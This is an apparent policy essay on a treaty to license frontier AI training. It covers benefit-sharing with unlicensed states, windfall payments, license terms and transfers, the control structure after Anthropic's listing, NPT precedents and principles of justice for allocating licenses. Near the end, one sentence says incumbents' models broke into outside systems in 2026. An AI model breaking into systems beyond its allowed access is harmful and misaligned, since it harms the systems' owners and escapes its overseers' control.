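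A provider could also lose its data centers in a war. When data centers in the Gulf came under attack in June 2026, outages disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighboring states that had no role in the conflict, according to Stauffacher. Access through several providers in different regions would reduce both dangers.

Access must also be worth more than what the market already supplies. Companies want foreign customers, and anyone can download good open models, so promising to sell models at the normal price would be no concession. Discounts would help more. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a $20 monthly subscription costs at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. But about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, which would keep many of them from using even a free model.

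*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests reducing the risk of misuse by offering older models, perhaps one to three generations behind the best, or models built for a narrow purpose such as healthcare. This might satisfy a health ministry, but a government that wanted to compete in AI would see it as a way to keep its country behind.

Some providers may offer benefits to reduce recipients' demand for frontier computing power of their own. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, advised Washington to support useful AI applications abroad partly for this reason. Lower demand would also make a licensing treaty easier to enforce, but recipients would have less bargaining power later because they would be further from building their own models.

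Training engineers makes a country less dependent if they stay. In 2022, only about one in five AI researchers trained in India remained there. A training program therefore needs research grants and computing time that people can use in their own country.

### Chips in return for safety rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead an agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would regulate frontier AI in their own territory and help keep dangerous systems from states outside the agreement. In return, the states that gained most from AI would share the benefits. Recipients could choose among cheaper models, help in adapting them, computing power reserved for running them, training and cash.

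A state that accepts the benefits gives up the freedom to host an unregulated developer or sell chips to anyone it likes. If it breaks the rules, the other members can expel it and cut off its supply of frontier hardware and software. This threat is credible because the United States and its allies contribute over 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

O'Keefe argues that the benefits must help recipients without giving them dangerous assets they could keep after leaving the agreement. This favors offering online access to models rather than their weights, and computing power in a member's data center rather than chips that a recipient could keep if it left.

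But the proposal offers recipients little protection against a provider that stops delivering benefits. O'Keefe suggests inspections and peer reviews to check compliance with safety standards. The treaty could also use these to check whether each provider had delivered its share, and suspend some of the recipients' obligations if it had not. Even then, a poor country that relaxed its safety rules in protest would put little pressure on the United States and might lose its chips.

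A rival offer could give a state without a license more leverage. O'Keefe expects the agreement to compete with Chinese technological aid that comes with fewer conditions. However, Wiaterek and Snoeij argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences which countries receive AI's benefits. A state that neither power is trying to win over may get very little from either.

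Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is a narrower version of the same exchange. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that an international agency had certified. To qualify to buy, a state would have to regulate frontier training, keep track of its chips and accept monitoring. Article III of the NPT similarly limits nuclear exports to inspected sites.

This would cost the providers little and would need only a few states to take an active part, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The threat of being cut off also grows with time, because chips become outdated quickly. If the computing power available at a given price doubled every two years, a country cut off for four years would have a quarter of the computing power that its original budget could then buy. It could still run older models for schools and hospitals,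 but it would struggle to compete at the frontier.

Sellers might change their terms often, and the recipient has no claim to compensation if they do. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported plans to replace the AI Diffusion Rule only a week before it was due to take effect. A treaty could require a year's notice before any cut-off, except when inspectors found a serious breach.

The proliferation risk comes from the chips, which a certified state could resell or use in secret. Belfield would give each chip an identification number and record every sale in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies. Inspectors would then check random samples of chips. Hardware that verifies a chip's location or limits its connections to other chips could make diversion harder, but researchers still need to show that a determined government couldn't disable it.

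Belfield accepts that the agreement would create a divide like the NPT's between those who may have a technology and those who may not. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips, might particularly resent losing access. But terms set by the United States can be acceptable to other states. In January 2026, Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026).

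### Models and tools that nobody can withdraw

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) combines the aims of redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities. Recipients would give up access to the most dangerous capabilities but would not necessarily have to give up AI development in general.

*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes practical steps from a workshop. India could use its public supercomputers to host models in many languages, train officials and give developers in partner countries free computing time. Companies could put patents into a shared pool, as drug companies have done for some medicines. Countries could also form groups around a common need, such as electricity or cloud computing, instead of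 negotiating as a single developing-country bloc.

Recipients would keep open models and datasets even if every sponsor withdrew, though they would have to pay for updates and for computers to run the models. Hosted services and computing credits could end as soon as funding ran out. Patent holders could grant irrevocable licenses, but these would not include the engineering knowledge needed to use the inventions.

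Open release is safe only for models that nobody can turn into a serious weapon. Stauffacher cites Apertus, a Swiss model with public weights, data and training methods, as one that other countries can adapt to their own languages and laws. For models below the licensing threshold, open release may be the best benefit for many countries, because it leaves them with a working tool that no foreign government can switch off. It would not compensate a country that wanted to sell frontier models itself.

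### A share of extreme profits

Money avoids some of these problems because each country can decide what it needs. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, designed the pledge to give away extreme profits that Bova and colleagues later added to their race model. The rate depends on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

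| Profits as a share of gross world product | Amount given away within this band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% |
| 1–10% | 20% |
| Over 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company earns $5 trillion in profit when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion ($24 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, slightly under 10% of its profit.

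At today's profits, companies would owe almost nothing under the clause. If gross world product is $120 trillion, a company owes nothing until its annual profit exceeds $120 billion, and it owes $10 billion only when that profit reaches $1.12 trillion. The clause is therefore useful as insurance against one company capturing a large part of the world economy, but it wouldn't raise enough money to fund a bargain that begins next year.

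Recipient states give up nothing under the original proposal, so it gives them no reason to forbid frontier training. A licensing treaty could require them to forbid it in exchange for payments, and suspend payments to any state that hosted an illegal project. The payments carry little direct proliferation risk because they transfer no technology, though a state could spend the money on chips.

Companies have some reasons to sign voluntarily. The Future of Humanity Institute's longer report on the proposal suggests that a pledge could attract employees, please customers and make foreign governments less likely to seize a company's assets. Bova and colleagues add that the clause could be written to take effect only after every competitor has signed, so that no company puts itself at a disadvantage. In their model, companies gain the most from joining when competition is most dangerous, and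 they seldom want to withdraw after learning who is ahead.

A promise to share profits is still easier to make before there are any. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to its nonprofit, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that a company could hide profits through accounting or refuse to pay. A recipient state could sue only if the contract gave it that right, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt the proceedings. The authority should therefore make payment a condition of the license and require the holder's government to guarantee it.

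Governments could tax the profits instead. A tax doesn't need the company's consent, but the money would mostly stay in the country that collected it. Voters may resist sending it abroad. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN's target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* criticizes both universal basic income and the windfall clause for relying on redistribution after AI has already concentrated wealth.

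Equity would give recipient states a claim before the largest profits arrived. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) cites Singapore and Abu Dhabi as governments that can collect AI gains through public investments as well as taxes. An international fund could also invest, by buying shares in AI companies and chipmakers and distributing the dividends. Alternatively, a project could set shares aside, as MacAskill's plan does with its 10% reserve.

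Shares would keep some value if the company stopped paying dividends, but their owner might not be able to sell them. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves, which shows that a state can legally own assets and still lose access to them in a serious dispute. Holding the shares through trustees in several countries would make a freeze harder, though any country where a company was incorporated could still interfere.

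### Dividing a $10 billion pool

Suppose the license holders pay $10 billion a year into a pool for 150 states with a combined population of 5 billion. Half is divided equally among the states and half in proportion to population. Each state gets about $33.3 million plus $1 for every resident. A state of 230 million people receives about $263 million, and a state of one million receives about $34 million.

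| Rule | State of 230 million | Per person | State of one million | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All divided equally | $67 million | $0.29 | $67 million | $66.67 |
| Half equally, half by population | $263 million | $1.14 | $34 million | $34.33 |
| All by population | $460 million | $2.00 | $2 million | $2.00 |

Small states would want equal shares, and large ones would want shares by population. If every state had one vote, the small states would probably win because there are more of them. A rule that mixes the two gives a small state enough to run a training program without leaving a large one with only a few cents per person.

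None of these rules bases a state's payment on what it gives up. If both were eligible, India would get about $1.5 billion under the mixed rule and South Korea about $85 million, although South Korea's AI industry may be much closer to the frontier than those of many larger countries. But paying states for their ability to build frontier models would encourage them to acquire it. It would be better to pay everyone by the public formula and offer capable states other benefits, such as a place in a shared project.

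The pool would be expensive for license holders. If each of six licenses brings in an extra $2 billion a year in rent, a $10 billion pool would take five-sixths of the total. Issuing more licenses might not help, because competition between holders would reduce the total rent, though it would also lower prices for customers in every country.

Recipients could also use the money to break the treaty. At $2 per chip-hour, $263 million would rent about 15,000 chips for a year or pay for nearly two training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Restricting the money to schools or hospitals would not solve this, because a government could move its own funds from those services to AI. Data centers would still have to check what their customers were training.

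Holders could protect recipients by putting a year's payments into escrow, an account controlled by a neutral party. If the holders stopped paying, recipients would have $10 billion to cover the next year while they looked for other suppliers. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, any of which could run the account. But a state with its money in an American bank would still depend on American law, so the account should be divided among several countries.

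### Why the nuclear bargain is hard to copy

Under the NPT, a country could give up nuclear weapons and still sell nuclear electricity. Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI, because the model that an unlicensed developer may not train could be the same one that writes software, designs drugs and earns billions of dollars. A state without a license may therefore lose an industry as well as a weapon, and cheap access to someone else's model doesn't replace the wages, taxes and expertise that come with developing one.

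The same chips can train a dangerous model or run a harmless one. O'Keefe points out that chips have far more benign uses than highly enriched uranium, so denying them to a country does more economic damage. Generous exports would reduce that damage but make secret training easier.

Most of the providers are companies, which can't promise benefits under a treaty and may raise prices, go bankrupt or lose their lead. Their governments can also interfere, as when an American order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 worldwide. Each state with a license holder should therefore guarantee the benefits itself. If a company failed, its state would have to pay for an equivalent service from another holder. The state also could not use export controls to cut off a recipient unless that recipient had broken the treaty.

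Even a state guarantee may fail if AI gives one country overwhelming power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks what recourse anyone would have if a party with sole control of AI development broke its promises. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that a country could stop its AI program but not dismantle it until the other side has delivered. That may work for China, but a country with no program has nothing to restart if the other side doesn't deliver. Such a country would be safer insisting on power stations, trained engineers and usable open models in the first years, and treating any share of distant profits as a bonus.

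## Setting duration, transfer and the admission of latecomers

The first allocation of licenses can become permanent without anyone choosing it. If licenses never expire, holders can sell them freely, and newcomers cannot apply, then the developers that qualified in the first year, or whoever bought their licenses, will still hold every license decades later.

### How long a license should last

A long license protects the holder's investment, while a short one makes it easier for a better developer to take over. *Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang, 2022) argues that no existing kind of license does both well. American phone companies have usually held 10- or 15-year radio licenses that they could expect to renew. *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses* (Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang, 2017) explains that this protects the companies' networks but also lets them block new uses of the spectrum or demand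 a share of the returns. For one band, the FCC proposed three-year licenses with no assurance of renewal after the second term. The industry objected that three years was too short to recover the cost of some equipment.

AI developers could make the same objection. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and the rest over a much longer period.

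A developer that loses its license keeps its data centers and can use them to run existing models or rent them to the next holder. Suppose a data center costs $20 billion, lasts five years, and earns $6 billion a year with a license and $2 billion without one. Ignoring interest, a data center licensed for T years earns 6T + 2(5 − T) billion dollars over its life, which covers its cost if T is at least 2.5, or 30 months. The minimum falls to 20 months if the center could earn $3 billion a year without a license, and rises to 40 months if it could earn nothing.

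Developers replace their models quickly, which favors short license terms. Anthropic's Fable 5 had a successor, Fable 5.2, within six months. At that pace, a three-year license covers about six generations of models and a 15-year license covers about 30, so a developer that was safe and capable when it received a long license could be unsafe or outdated before the license expires.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) offers an argument for longer license terms. It estimates that a small improvement in capability is worth 17% more to society than to the developer that makes it, so developers invest too little if their rivals' strategies stay the same. However, states may accept some lost investment under a treaty meant to slow a dangerous race.

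Three years looks like a reasonable term. It is long enough to recover the cost in the main example and would include two of the 18-month reviews suggested for China. If the authority staggered the terms, two of six licenses would come up for renewal every year.

Milgrom and colleagues warn that a license nobody expects to renew becomes a "lame duck", because its holder stops investing. An AI developer in the last year of such a license might also cut its security budget or rush through one last large training run. The authority could limit the computing power a holder may use each year and keep a deposit until the holder passes a final security inspection. The duty to protect model weights should continue after the license ends, because the weights will still be worth stealing.

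### What counts as a change of control

A license can also change hands before it expires. If a holder sells its license, the authority can check the buyer against the entry criteria. If two holders merge, the new company should give back one of its two licenses. A foreign takeover could change how many licenses each state has. If the United States had three licenses and China two, a Chinese company that bought an American holder would reverse those numbers. The license should therefore return to the sponsoring state whenever control of the company moves abroad.

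A stock-market listing is harder to judge, because the new shareholders may own a large part of the company without having any control over it. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had paid another $26 billion for Class N shares, which carry almost no voting rights. Together these buyers got less than a tenth of the company.

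Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes who has the power instead. The seven founders jointly own a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no right to profits. That vote elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. Whether the listing changed control depends on the test:

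| Test | Result for Anthropic's listing |
|---|---|
| Most of the shares change owners | No change |
| Someone gains a majority of the general shareholder vote | Change; the founders gained one |
| Someone gains the power to elect most of the board | No change; the trust already had it |

The board test gives the most sensible answer, because the listing left the trust's majority in place. But control could shift without anyone selling the company. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The trustees appoint their own successors, so a few replacements could change the trust's direction. Mowshowitz (2026) also concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the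 trust.

A foreign investor could also gain influence over Anthropic by buying shares from Amazon or Google. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both in Class N shares, which generally become voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. A foreign fund that bought Amazon's stake would therefore get votes that Amazon doesn't have. The founders could outvote the fund while their share of the vote lasted. After that, Anthropic would elect its directors in three groups for three-year terms, a traditional defense against hostile takeovers, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

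The authority should have to approve any change in who can elect most of the board, order a training run or obtain the model weights. Ordinary share trading would need no approval, though holders could report stakes above 10%. The authority would also need to see private documents. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in October 2026 that the agreement governing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was not public. Holders could give the authority advance notice of major changes, much like the notice to trustees described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

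If a license could serve as security for a loan, a creditor might also end up with it after a default. Broadcom, for example, supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. The treaty should forbid using licenses as security and state what happens to them in a bankruptcy. In 2003 the US Supreme Court ruled that the FCC could not cancel the radio licenses of NextWave, a bankrupt phone company, just because the company had missed its payments.

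### Licenses that are always for sale

Under Weyl and Zhang's depreciating license, a newcomer would not have to wait for a term to end. The license has no expiry date, but it works as follows:

1. The holder states a price for its license.
2. Every year, the holder pays the authority a fixed percentage of that price.
3. If anyone offers the stated price, the holder must sell.

At a rate of 5%, a holder that declares its license to be worth $50 billion pays $2.5 billion a year. Six licenses at that price would raise $15 billion a year, more than the $10 billion pool for states without a license. At $10 billion each, they would raise only $3 billion a year.

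The fee discourages holders from stating too high a price, and the forced sale discourages them from stating one that is too low. Suppose a license is worth $50 billion to its holder, and the chance that a buyer appears during the year is 7% at a stated price of $40 billion, 5% at $50 billion and 3% at $60 billion.

| Stated price | Fee at 5% | Expected gain or loss from a sale | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
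| $40 billion | $2.0 billion | −$0.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| $50 billion | $2.5 billion | 0 | $2.5 billion |
| $60 billion | $3.0 billion | +$0.3 billion | $2.7 billion |

Stating the true value costs the holder least here because the fee rate equals the chance of a sale at that price. In general, if the license is worth V, the stated price is p, the rate is r and the chance of a sale is q, the holder's net cost is rp − q(p − V). A rate well above the chance of a sale leads holders to understate the value. At a 15% rate, stating $40 billion would save the holder $1.5 billion in fees and add only $0.7 billion in expected losses.

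Milgrom and colleagues suggest a rate of 10–20% for radio licenses. That would probably be too high for AI, because only a few developers qualify and most of them would already have a license.

Buyers would need security screening because the holder can't refuse them. Without it, a hostile government could buy a license through a front company, or a developer that had failed the safety criteria could get one by paying the stated price. A rival might buy a license just to shut down its competitor. The authority should therefore keep a list of approved buyers, check who owns and finances them, and let nobody hold two licenses. The sale should cover only the permission to train, so that the buyer doesn't get the seller's model weights.

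The scheme would not work if states held the licenses. The US government could state a price of $1 trillion and pay $50 billion a year, less than a tenth of its military budget, to make sure that nobody bought its license. If it stated a realistic price instead, China could try to buy the license, but Washington would almost certainly refuse to sell, and no court could force it to. The scheme therefore suits companies competing for licenses within one state's allotment.

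Milgrom and colleagues also describe a "foothold auction", which would fit a three-year term. The authority auctions the license every three years, but the current holder keeps a stake in it. With a depreciation rate of 10% a year, that stake is about 70%. If the winning bid is $50 billion, a holder that is outbid gets $35 billion, and one that wins pays $15 billion. Milgrom and colleagues expect licenses to change hands more slowly this way than under the always-for-sale version. For AI, though, a scheduled auction would give the authority time to screen bidders. The first holders should have to pay for their licenses, because otherwise a company could get one free and collect $35 billion three years later.

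### What happens when a treaty has no door

Because of its 1967 cut-off date, the NPT can't admit a new nuclear-weapon state without an amendment. After India's 1974 test, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group barred most nuclear trade with states that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection, exempting the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. India would not open its weapons sites, so the rule shut it out of most of the market.

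In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India after a three-year American campaign. Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* reports that six countries led calls for trade to end if India conducted another nuclear test. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted longest, but the group adopted the waiver on September 6 without an automatic cut-off. Because the group decides by consensus, a single member could block a later attempt to end the trade.

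India promised to continue its moratorium on testing and to accept inspections at some civilian sites. It kept its weapons and could continue to make more. Singh (2008) welcomed the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream" in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*. In effect, India got civilian nuclear trade on easier terms than the states that had joined the treaty and renounced nuclear weapons. Pakistan and Israel, which also have nuclear weapons and never joined, got no such waiver.

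A licensing treaty that permanently fixed who holds the licenses could end the same way. Suppose an Indian developer reaches the frontier in 2032 and no license is available. The United States might want India's support enough to press chip-exporting countries for an exception. India would then develop frontier models on terms written for it alone, while countries without a powerful ally would remain excluded.

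### Three doors for AI

| Door | When a license becomes available | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rising cap | The authority adds licenses over time | More holders, and so more risk |
| Vacancy rule | A holder closes, merges or loses its license | Newcomers may wait for years |
| Periodic re-award | A holder's term ends | Existing holders may refuse to leave |

A rising cap would meet the least resistance because nobody has to give up a license. But if each holder has an independent 2% risk, going from six holders to eight would raise the total risk from 11.4% to 14.9%. To keep the total at 11.4%, each holder's risk would have to fall to about 1.5%. The authority should therefore raise the cap only after evidence that development has become safer, and not on a fixed timetable.

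Admitting newcomers only when a license falls vacant keeps the number of holders constant but makes admission a matter of luck. If each of six holders had a 5% chance of losing its license each year, the chance of at least one vacancy within three years would be 60%. Applicants would also gain from getting a holder disqualified, whether by reporting real violations or inventing them. And if the license went back to the same state's allotment, the vacancy would not help applicants from other countries.

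Re-awarding licenses periodically gives newcomers regular, predictable chances to enter. With staggered three-year terms, they could compete for two of the six licenses every year. Periodic re-awarding is also the most politically difficult option, because a government might defend a leading company that lost its license. Compensation from a foothold auction would make losing less painful.

Re-award looks best for companies within a state's allotment, and the authority could fill vacancies through the same process. New states need a separate admission process, because a country without an allotment has nothing to re-award. The treaty could let them apply under published conditions, with a decision due within a year. Approved applicants would get a new license if the cap had room, or otherwise the next vacancy. No existing holder should have a veto. Applicants should also need several years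 of compliance, so that states can't earn a license by training illegally.

### The 1995 extension of the NPT

In 1995 a majority of the NPT's members had to choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. Many states without nuclear weapons were disappointed by the lack of disarmament. They feared that an indefinite extension would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*.

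Indonesia and its partners proposed renewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for 25 years at a time. The United Nations (1995) record of the meeting lists 14 sponsors for this plan and 111 for Canada's proposal to extend the treaty indefinitely. The treaty had 178 members, so Canada's side already had more than the 90 votes it needed, and its opponents could only bargain over the conditions.

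On May 11, 1995, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote, as part of what the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) calls a "politically binding package". In return, states without nuclear weapons got a set of principles on disarmament and a stronger process for reviewing progress every five years.

They lost the chance to make the next renewal depend on that progress. Under Indonesia's plan, the nuclear powers would have faced another decision in 2020. Instead, the treaty continued after the 2015 review conference failed to agree on a substantive final document. Some of what the states received in 1995 also proved weak. One of the principles required full inspections as a condition of new nuclear supplies, and WILPF, a women's peace organization, argued in 2008 that the India waiver violated it.

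Supporters of extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely had a good reason, since any expiry date would have put the ban on new nuclear-weapon states at risk along with the privilege of the existing ones. An AI treaty could avoid this by separating the ban from the privilege. The ban on unlicensed training would be permanent, but the allocation of licenses would expire every nine years unless a majority of the states without licenses voted to renew it. If they refused, license holders could keep running the models they already had but could not train new frontier models until the treaty's members agreed on a new allocation.

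## Testing an allocation against principles of justice

States that vote on whether to renew an allocation need a standard for judging it. Of the similar cases, philosophers have debated the right to emit greenhouse gases the longest. In both cases, the safe total is limited, a few early users have taken most of it, and everyone faces the danger. But the right standard for a frontier license depends on whether the license is a valuable good, a burden or an office.

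### A good, a burden or an office

If a license is a good, its main value is the license rent, and the relevant principles are about who needs or deserves the money.

A license holder must also pay for security, testing and insurance that protect everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* describes three principles for sharing such costs, under which the payers should be those who caused the problem, those who benefited from it, or those who can best afford it. These principles often conflict in climate policy, partly because many past emitters are dead, but in AI they mostly assign the costs to the same companies, since those that drove the race still exist, are rich and are profiting from it.

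A license can also be seen as an office held in trust, like a judge's. Nobody is entitled to be a judge because they need the salary or applied first. A judge must be competent, act for others and be open to removal. On this view, dividing licenses equally makes little sense, but people who bear the risk should have a say in who holds them.

A frontier license gives its holder permission to train, produces economic rent, and carries safety costs. A treaty can allocate these separately. It could share the rent widely, charge the safety costs to those who profit, and give the permission to train to whoever is most competent and accountable. Some conflicts between principles of justice disappear once each principle applies only to the part of the license it suits.

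### Equality, need and contribution

**Equal shares** could mean an equal share for each state or for each person. With six licenses and 193 UN members, each state would get 3% of a license. Dividing by population would give India and China about one license each and the United States a quarter of one. Forethought objects to counting by state because around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

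The political philosopher Simon Caney supports equality worldwide but opposes equal emission rights. He points out in *Just Emissions* (2012) that people have unequal needs. For example, someone who relies on medical equipment uses more electricity. Emissions also matter only because of what they let people do. If two people live equally well, one on coal power and the other on solar, the second has no complaint about emitting less. By the same reasoning, a country that can buy the best models as cheaply and reliably as the license holders' home countries has little complaint about access to AI.

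**Priority to the worst off** gives extra weight to benefits for the poorest. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*). If six licenses each earned $2 billion a year in rent, dividing all of it among those people would give each about $15 a year, or five days' income. That is more than most of them would gain from a license their government couldn't use.

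**Sufficiency** requires that everyone have enough, regardless of how much the richest have. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the human-rights claim to a technology is strongest when people can't secure a basic right without it, as with some medicines in an epidemic. They doubt that most uses of AI meet this test today, though they might later. The claim also ends once people's basic needs are met. Sufficiency therefore supports a guarantee of access to useful AI, but not a right to build frontier models.

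**Reward for contribution** favors the developers, who took risks and did difficult work. But their models also learned from the writing of millions of people and built on decades of published research. A contribution can also justify a reward without justifying exclusive control. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than a century. Many women and babies died who might have lived. In 1723 another surgeon made public a similar device that he had invented independently. Several AI developers are within months of one another, so each may mainly be bringing advances forward by a few months.

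**Common heritage** treats a resource as belonging to humanity, as the law of the sea does with seabed minerals. René Cassin, who helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, thought of science this way. The principle would support a royalty on frontier models more clearly than it would support common ownership of them, since under the law of the sea a miner owns the minerals it lawfully extracts.

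**Non-domination** requires that no one be able to interfere in another's life at will, without having to answer for it. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could stop being kind at any time. By this standard, a country whose hospitals depend on a model that a foreign government can switch off is in a weak position even if the service never fails.

### Whether prior use creates a claim

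Prior use is the hardest principle to judge, and incumbents have the most to gain from it. Caney once wrote that, to his knowledge, no moral or political philosopher defended grandfathering. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, took up the challenge with an argument based on John Locke's theory of property:

1. Settlers begin to farm common land that nobody manages.
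2. They may take land if nobody ends up worse off (the "enough-and-as-good" condition) and if they take no more than they can use (the "no-waste" condition).
3. When any new farm would harm others, settlement stops. Existing farmers keep their plots, however unequal, and newcomers must buy from them.
4. The atmosphere could once absorb emissions harmlessly, so early industries gained a similar claim. Nobody can fence off air, so the claim takes the form of a quota.

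Countries kept increasing their emissions long after those emissions became harmful. Bovens would give them some credit for investments made before that point and require them to make amends for emissions after it.

Bovens does not think early users should keep their advantage forever. If a lake became crowded in 1960 and the authorities licensed only the boats already there, latecomers would miss out on a hobby, which seems tolerable. But freezing each country's emissions at 1960 levels would have kept poor countries from industrializing, which is not tolerable. An owner must therefore continue to meet Locke's conditions, at least roughly, after acquiring the property.

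Taking good care of property also strengthens an owner's claim to it. Bovens uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a drought that dries up every well but one. The owner of the last well may not charge whatever the villagers can be made to pay if it survived by luck, but has a better claim if it survived because the owner looked after it. That claim weakens when the well passes to an idle heir.

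Early AI developers meet Locke's conditions fairly well, because training a language model in 2019 didn't stop anyone else from training one. It is less clear when training stopped being harmless. If governments would tolerate a total risk of 10% and each project independently added 2%, they could license five projects, and a sixth would raise the total to 11.4%. But nobody can measure the risk that precisely. Unlike early industrialists, the leading developers also can't plead ignorance of the risk. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies went on to train larger models.

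The incumbents' care of the technology is also questionable, since their models broke into outside systems in 2026. Whether a license is more like a boat permit or an emission quota depends on what outsiders receive. If outsiders get good, cheap models, they lose less by being excluded, and the incumbents' claim is stronger.

Knight (2012), in *What is grandfathering?*, objects to Bovens's Lockean argument for grandfathering on the grounds that later generations never had the first users' chance to claim a share, because nothing was left. Schuessler (2017), in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, also thinks the argument fails, but offers a different defense.

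### Knight's moderate version

Knight distinguishes three versions of grandfathering. In the strong version, past use alone determines everyone's share. In the weak version, it only breaks ties. Knight defends a moderate version in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (Knight, 2013), where past use is always a reason for a larger share but other reasons can outweigh it.

The argument rests on the burden of adjusting. If two equally rich countries emit 10 tons and 5 tons and must cut their total to 10, equal shares would force the high emitter to cut 5 tons and the low emitter none. Knight suggests 6 and 4, so that the high emitter cuts 4 tons and the low emitter 1. If either country instead had to share the 10 tons with a poor country, the poor country would get more than half, perhaps 6 tons when paired with the high emitter and 7 when paired with the low one.

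An AI developer has adjustment costs too. In the earlier example of a $20 billion data center, losing the license would cost the developer $4 billion a year. But Knight counts losses to people's welfare, and a company has no welfare of its own. Its engineers could probably find other work, and many of its shareholders are rich. These costs are a reason to give an incumbent time to adjust or some compensation, but a weak reason to give it a license.

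Knight also discusses who should pay such compensation. Knight agrees with the philosopher Axel Gosseries that men who lose unfair privileges at work can't claim compensation from women, but thinks the men who lose most could still receive something from the men who lose least. By the same reasoning, the developers that win licenses could compensate those that lose them, while poor countries should pay nothing.

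Some people defend grandfathering only on the grounds that powerful states would not sign without it. Knight compares this to paying protection money, which may be the right choice but doesn't make the demand just. An allocation of three licenses to the United States, two to China and one to everyone else is partly a concession of this kind. The United States would get the most because it can most easily refuse to sign.

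### Where licenses differ from emission rights

Under Knight's moderate version of grandfathering, past use might justify a slightly larger quota. A treaty can do this with emissions by splitting 10 tons into 6 and 4, but it can't split a single license. The incumbent's past use would either decide who gets the whole license or have no effect on the outcome. To keep the moderate version, negotiators would have to divide something else, such as a compute budget.

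It also matters more who holds an AI license than who holds an emissions permit, because a ton of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, while a careless AI developer is more dangerous than a careful one. No claim based on equality, need or past use should therefore override the safety criteria.

Emissions give a country little direct power over others, but a frontier model might. Caney objected to equal emission rights on the grounds that justice concerns a person's whole package of goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voting rights are a possible exception. A government can't fairly take away someone's vote and give them a larger pension instead. Caney's objection works well against equal shares of license rent, which money can replace, but less well against an equal say in who controls frontier AI.

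### Lotteries and rotation

When several applicants have equal claims to something indivisible, a lottery gives each an equal chance. It can also reflect unequal claims. If an incumbent gets six tickets and a newcomer gets four, past use counts for something without deciding the result, much as in Knight's division of 10 tons. The loser still gets nothing, so the draw is fairer if the winner shares the rent.

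A lottery makes less sense if the license is an office. Ancient Athens filled most public offices by lot but elected its generals, because a bad general could lose a war. If one applicant is clearly safer than another, the people at risk could reasonably object to drawing lots. A lottery is easier to defend when judges can't tell the applicants apart. In the earlier contest, one applicant won by 7.95 to 7.70, but a small change in the weights reversed the result. The authority could announce in advance that it will draw lots whenever the gap is that small.

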